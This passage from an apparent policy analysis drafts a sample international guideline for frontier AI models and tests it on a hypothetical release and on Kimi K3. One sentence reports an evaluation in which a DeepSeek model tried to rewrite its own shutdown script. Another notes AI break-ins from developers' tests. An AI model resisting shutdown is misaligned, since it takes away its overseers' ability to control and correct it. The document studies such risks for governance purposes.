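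However, FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. The understanding may have reinforced the decline, but it can't have caused all of it.

By late 2018 American officials thought the agreement had broken down. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November that China was well beyond its bounds. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By the American account, restraint lasted between two and three years.

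The threat of sanctions had made breaking the promise less attractive. By 2018 the two countries were fighting a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping American goodwill. This is only one possible explanation, but it suggests that an AI promise would also depend on the rest of the relationship. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

American investigators could at least detect many of the break-ins, and both governments had agreed fairly precisely on what to stop. Neither is yet true of "minimum guardrails". Britain obtained a promise similar to the 2015 one from Xi that October, and G20 leaders adopted the principle in November, less than two months after the Washington summit. The wider endorsement gave other victims a text to cite, but it did not make China's restraint last longer.

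## A sample guideline tested on one model release

The ten clauses below are an illustration, and no government has proposed them. Governments would endorse the text and ask developers in their territory to follow it, much as the G7 did with the Hiroshima code. Most of the wording comes from documents that states or companies already use.

### The illustrative text

1. Scope. The guideline covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including reinforcement learning. It also covers any model that does as well as one of these in cyber or biological tests.

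   Follows the EU's compute threshold. Small developers with distilled models would object most.

2. Testing. Before first releasing a model outside the company, the developer tests it for at least 20 business days, including with its safeguards removed. It gives a national AI institute access for the same period and publishes a summary of the results.

   Follows the EU code. The United States would object if this began to look like a licence.

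3. Restricted access. The developer offers abilities above the lines in clauses 5 and 6 only to users it has vetted. It publishes its criteria, which do not include nationality.

   Follows the release of Claude Mythos 5. The United States would object to the part about nationality.

4. Open weights. The developer decides on open release separately. It publishes the weights no sooner than 30 days after offering the model on its own servers, and only if the model stays below both lines with its safeguards removed.

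   Follows part of DeepSeek's new policy. China would object.

5. Cyber misuse. A model is above the cyber line if, without human help, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in widely used software, or take over a well-protected test network.

   Follows two of Meta's thresholds. Developers whose models are already above the line would object.

6. Biological misuse. A model is above the biological line if it gives people with basic scientific training meaningful help in making or using a biological weapon, compared with the tools of 2023. If the developer can't rule this out, it treats the model as above the line.

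   Follows the Seoul ministerial statement and OpenAI's practice. Developers would object to the second sentence.

7. High-risk uses. Anyone who uses the model in critical infrastructure ensures that a trained person can override it. Nobody uses it to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, or to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

   Follows the EU AI Act and the Biden-Xi statement. Human rights groups would object that it leaves out surveillance.

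8. Incident notice. A developer with good reason to think its model has entered another organisation's systems without permission tells its government within 6 hours if the incident is urgent. The government warns other states within another 18. Routine incidents can wait five days.

   Follows the planned US-China channel and the nuclear accident convention. Intelligence agencies would object.

9. Yearly report. The developer reports how many covered models it released, how many it had finished testing first, and how many incidents and near misses it had. A named auditor checks the figures.

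   Follows the OECD's reports and the White House accord. Companies would object to publishing the numbers.

10. Revision. Technical agencies review clauses 1, 5 and 6 every year and can change them by a two-thirds vote. Other changes need consensus.

    Follows California's yearly review. Any government that expected to lose a vote would object.

Clause 6 adds little to the wording on weapons that ministers accepted at Seoul, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The sample specifies how skilled the people receiving help are, what to compare the model with, and what the developer should do when the evidence is unclear.

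Near misses go in the yearly report, to limit the number of notices under clause 8. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### What the developer would have to do

Suppose a developer has trained the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Its government has endorsed the sample guideline. With its safeguards removed, the model finds 40 serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks for nine of them. Novices do hardly better on biology problems with the model than with the tools available in 2023. The developer wants to publish the weights.

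| Clause | What the developer does | What evidence it shows | Who can tell whether it complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Confirms that the model is covered | Numbers of parameters and training tokens | Its government, if it sees the training records |
| 2. Testing | Tests for four weeks, with and without safeguards | A dated summary | The institute |
| 3. Restricted access | Lets only vetted defenders use the model to write attacks | Published criteria and the number of users accepted | An auditor; rejected applicants see only their own case |
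| 4. Open weights | Keeps the weights back | None needed | Anyone |
| 5. Cyber misuse | Reports that the model is above the line | The nine working attacks, shown in confidence | The institute |
| 6. Biological misuse | Explains why it can rule out meaningful help | Test results, with sensitive details removed | The institute; the public sees a summary |
| 7. High-risk uses | Puts the limits in its terms of use | The terms | Mostly its customers' regulators |
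| 8. Incident notice | Monitors its tests and reports any break-in | Activity logs | Often only the developer, unless the victim notices |
| 9. Yearly report | Counts this model among its releases | The report and the auditor's name | The auditor |
| 10. Revision | Nothing yet | None | Other governments can see how its agency votes |

The outcome depends on clause 4. The nine attacks put the model above the cyber line, so the developer can't publish the weights. It can offer the model on its own servers after four weeks of testing, with safeguards for the public and fuller access for vetted defenders. It could also train a weaker version for open release, if experts could not easily restore the missing skills. In the meantime, it should report all 40 flaws to the software's makers. The White House order of June provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of such flaws.

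If the developer publishes the weights anyway, everyone will know within hours, but nobody will be able to reverse the release. Misuse could also be cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

A model can behave very differently when tested without safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

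OpenAI has shown what good evidence might look like. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that OpenAI made this judgement without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Clause 2 therefore has an institute examine the model at the same time.

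The public also needs to know what the institute looked at. In September, advocates for American AI policy sent President Trump ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking him to publish the framework for the voluntary American review. The summary in clause 2 should at least cover which abilities the institute tested and for how long.

The testing period could itself trigger clause 8. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported a fourth break-in from its own tests by the end of September.

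### Kimi K3, the nearest real case

The Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI tested the model after its release and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were due. Foreign institutes can therefore check an open-weight model before its weights are released if the developer offers a hosted version first.

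| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Tasks in which it took full control by exploiting a known browser flaw | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but clause 5 refers to a well-protected network, and the simulated network was not well protected. These results would probably have put the model below the cyber line, although the institutes ran only a limited set of tests. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the sample text would not have blocked the release of a model below the line for that reason.

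Under clause 4, Moonshot would still have had to wait until 15 August, 19 days longer than it planned. A company starting from scratch would need about eight weeks between starting tests and publishing the weights, even if the model passed everything. That delay is a disadvantage for a developer trying to keep up with rivals, which explains why some would rather leave the guideline than follow it.

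### Changing one fact at a time

| What changes | Hosted release | Open release | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After testing, with cyber safeguards | No | 4 |
| Training compute is ten times higher | The same | No | 4 |
| The weights stay closed | The same | Not planned | 3 |
| The biological result is uncertain | Needs biological safeguards too | No, even if the developer solves the cyber problem | 6 |

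Ten times the compute would bring training to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The model was already covered, and every later clause depends on what it can do, so the outcome stays the same if the test results do. (In practice, a larger training run would probably produce a more capable model, and the developer would have to repeat the tests.)

Compute would matter more if the drafters had chosen California's threshold of 10^26, because the original model would fall below it and only the second sentence of clause 1 could cover it. This is close to the approach the Frontier Model Forum suggests, which uses compute as a first signal and then compares the model with a reference model. The definition that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced at Seoul would be a poor substitute because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It could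 therefore exempt developers that trail the leaders, as could the first White House pledge.

If the weights stay closed, clause 3 governs who gets the model's full cyber abilities. The public can use the model with safeguards, and a hospital's security staff can apply for more access. Compliance is harder to check than under clause 4, because outsiders can't watch the developer choose its customers. It also matters who approves those customers. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes a request that GPT-5.6's users be approved customer by customer, which gives a government a lot of influence over who can defend themselves. The June order does at least mention rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get access to defensive tools. Published criteria could include similar organisations in other countries.

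Suppose the biological tests are as inconclusive as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so the model might help novices substantially or not at all. The second sentence of clause 6 then puts the model above the biological line. The developer must restrict biological help on its own servers, and can't publish the weights even if it removes the model's ability to write attacks. Without that sentence, the developer could choose whichever interpretation of the result suited it best.

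Developers often won't have conclusive results within 20 business days, so that clause would probably hold back some harmless models. A developer that expects this problem could leave the most sensitive biological data out of training, but it has to decide months before it sees any results.

### Weaker and stronger wording

Testing and open weights would probably be the most disputed clauses. Drafters could move either of them a long way in both directions:

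| Clause | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Testing | Developers should test models for serious risks before release, as appropriate. | Developers release a model only after a national institute has approved the test results. |
| 4. Open weights | Developers are encouraged to put strong safeguards on open-weight models. | Developers publish weights only after two institutes, one of them foreign, have confirmed that the model is below both lines. |

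Nearly every government that attended the AI summits, including the United States and China, could sign the weaker testing clause. But the invented developer could test its model for one afternoon with the refusals switched on, see it decline to write attacks, and release it without breaking the guideline.

The stronger testing clause would have some support. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called in September for mandatory safety testing and perhaps a UN-backed institution. The United States would almost certainly refuse a clause so close to a licence, although American opinion isn't uniform. A discussion draft in Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. Under the stronger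 clause, the invented model could not reach even the public servers until the institute agreed. This would give the most protection of the available options, but it would also mean a long wait if the institute were short of staff.

The sample's wording seems a reasonable middle course. Its four weeks are shorter than the six-week delay that Anthropic, a leading developer, has just chosen for its new model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China dialogue next take up what developers must do before release, so the clause might first be discussed there.

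The weaker version of the guideline on open weights is close to what all 21 APEC economies accepted in Chengdu. It would let the invented developer publish its weights immediately, because the company could call even weak refusals a strong safeguard. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

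The stronger version would give rival governments much better evidence about each other's models. But it would also let a foreign institute block a Chinese or American company's release, which neither government is likely to accept. Without China and the United States, the clause would cover few of the models it was written for.

China might accept something closer to the sample guideline. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for hosted and open release, so a model can pass one and fail the other. According to ChinaTechNews, the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models. Clause 4 uses fixed thresholds instead, because a comparison with released models might let the invented model qualify once another developer published a similar one.

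Beijing may also want to hold back some models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to protect national security. Keeping a model from foreigners is a different aim from keeping it from criminals, but the discussions suggest that China's support for open weights has limits.

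In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) expects Chinese officials to restrict open releases only when risks they can't reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He thinks a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might change their minds, though they could respond with better safeguards instead of a ban. He is less sure what level of cyber ability would, since China's networks are already vulnerable and its officials can watch what happens to the Americans first.

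One possible compromise is therefore to keep clause 4's firm limit for biology, a danger both governments fear, and to recommend only testing and the 30-day wait for cyber. China would be much more likely to sign. But the invented developer could then publish a model that writes working attacks on widely used software, and defenders would have had a month to prepare.
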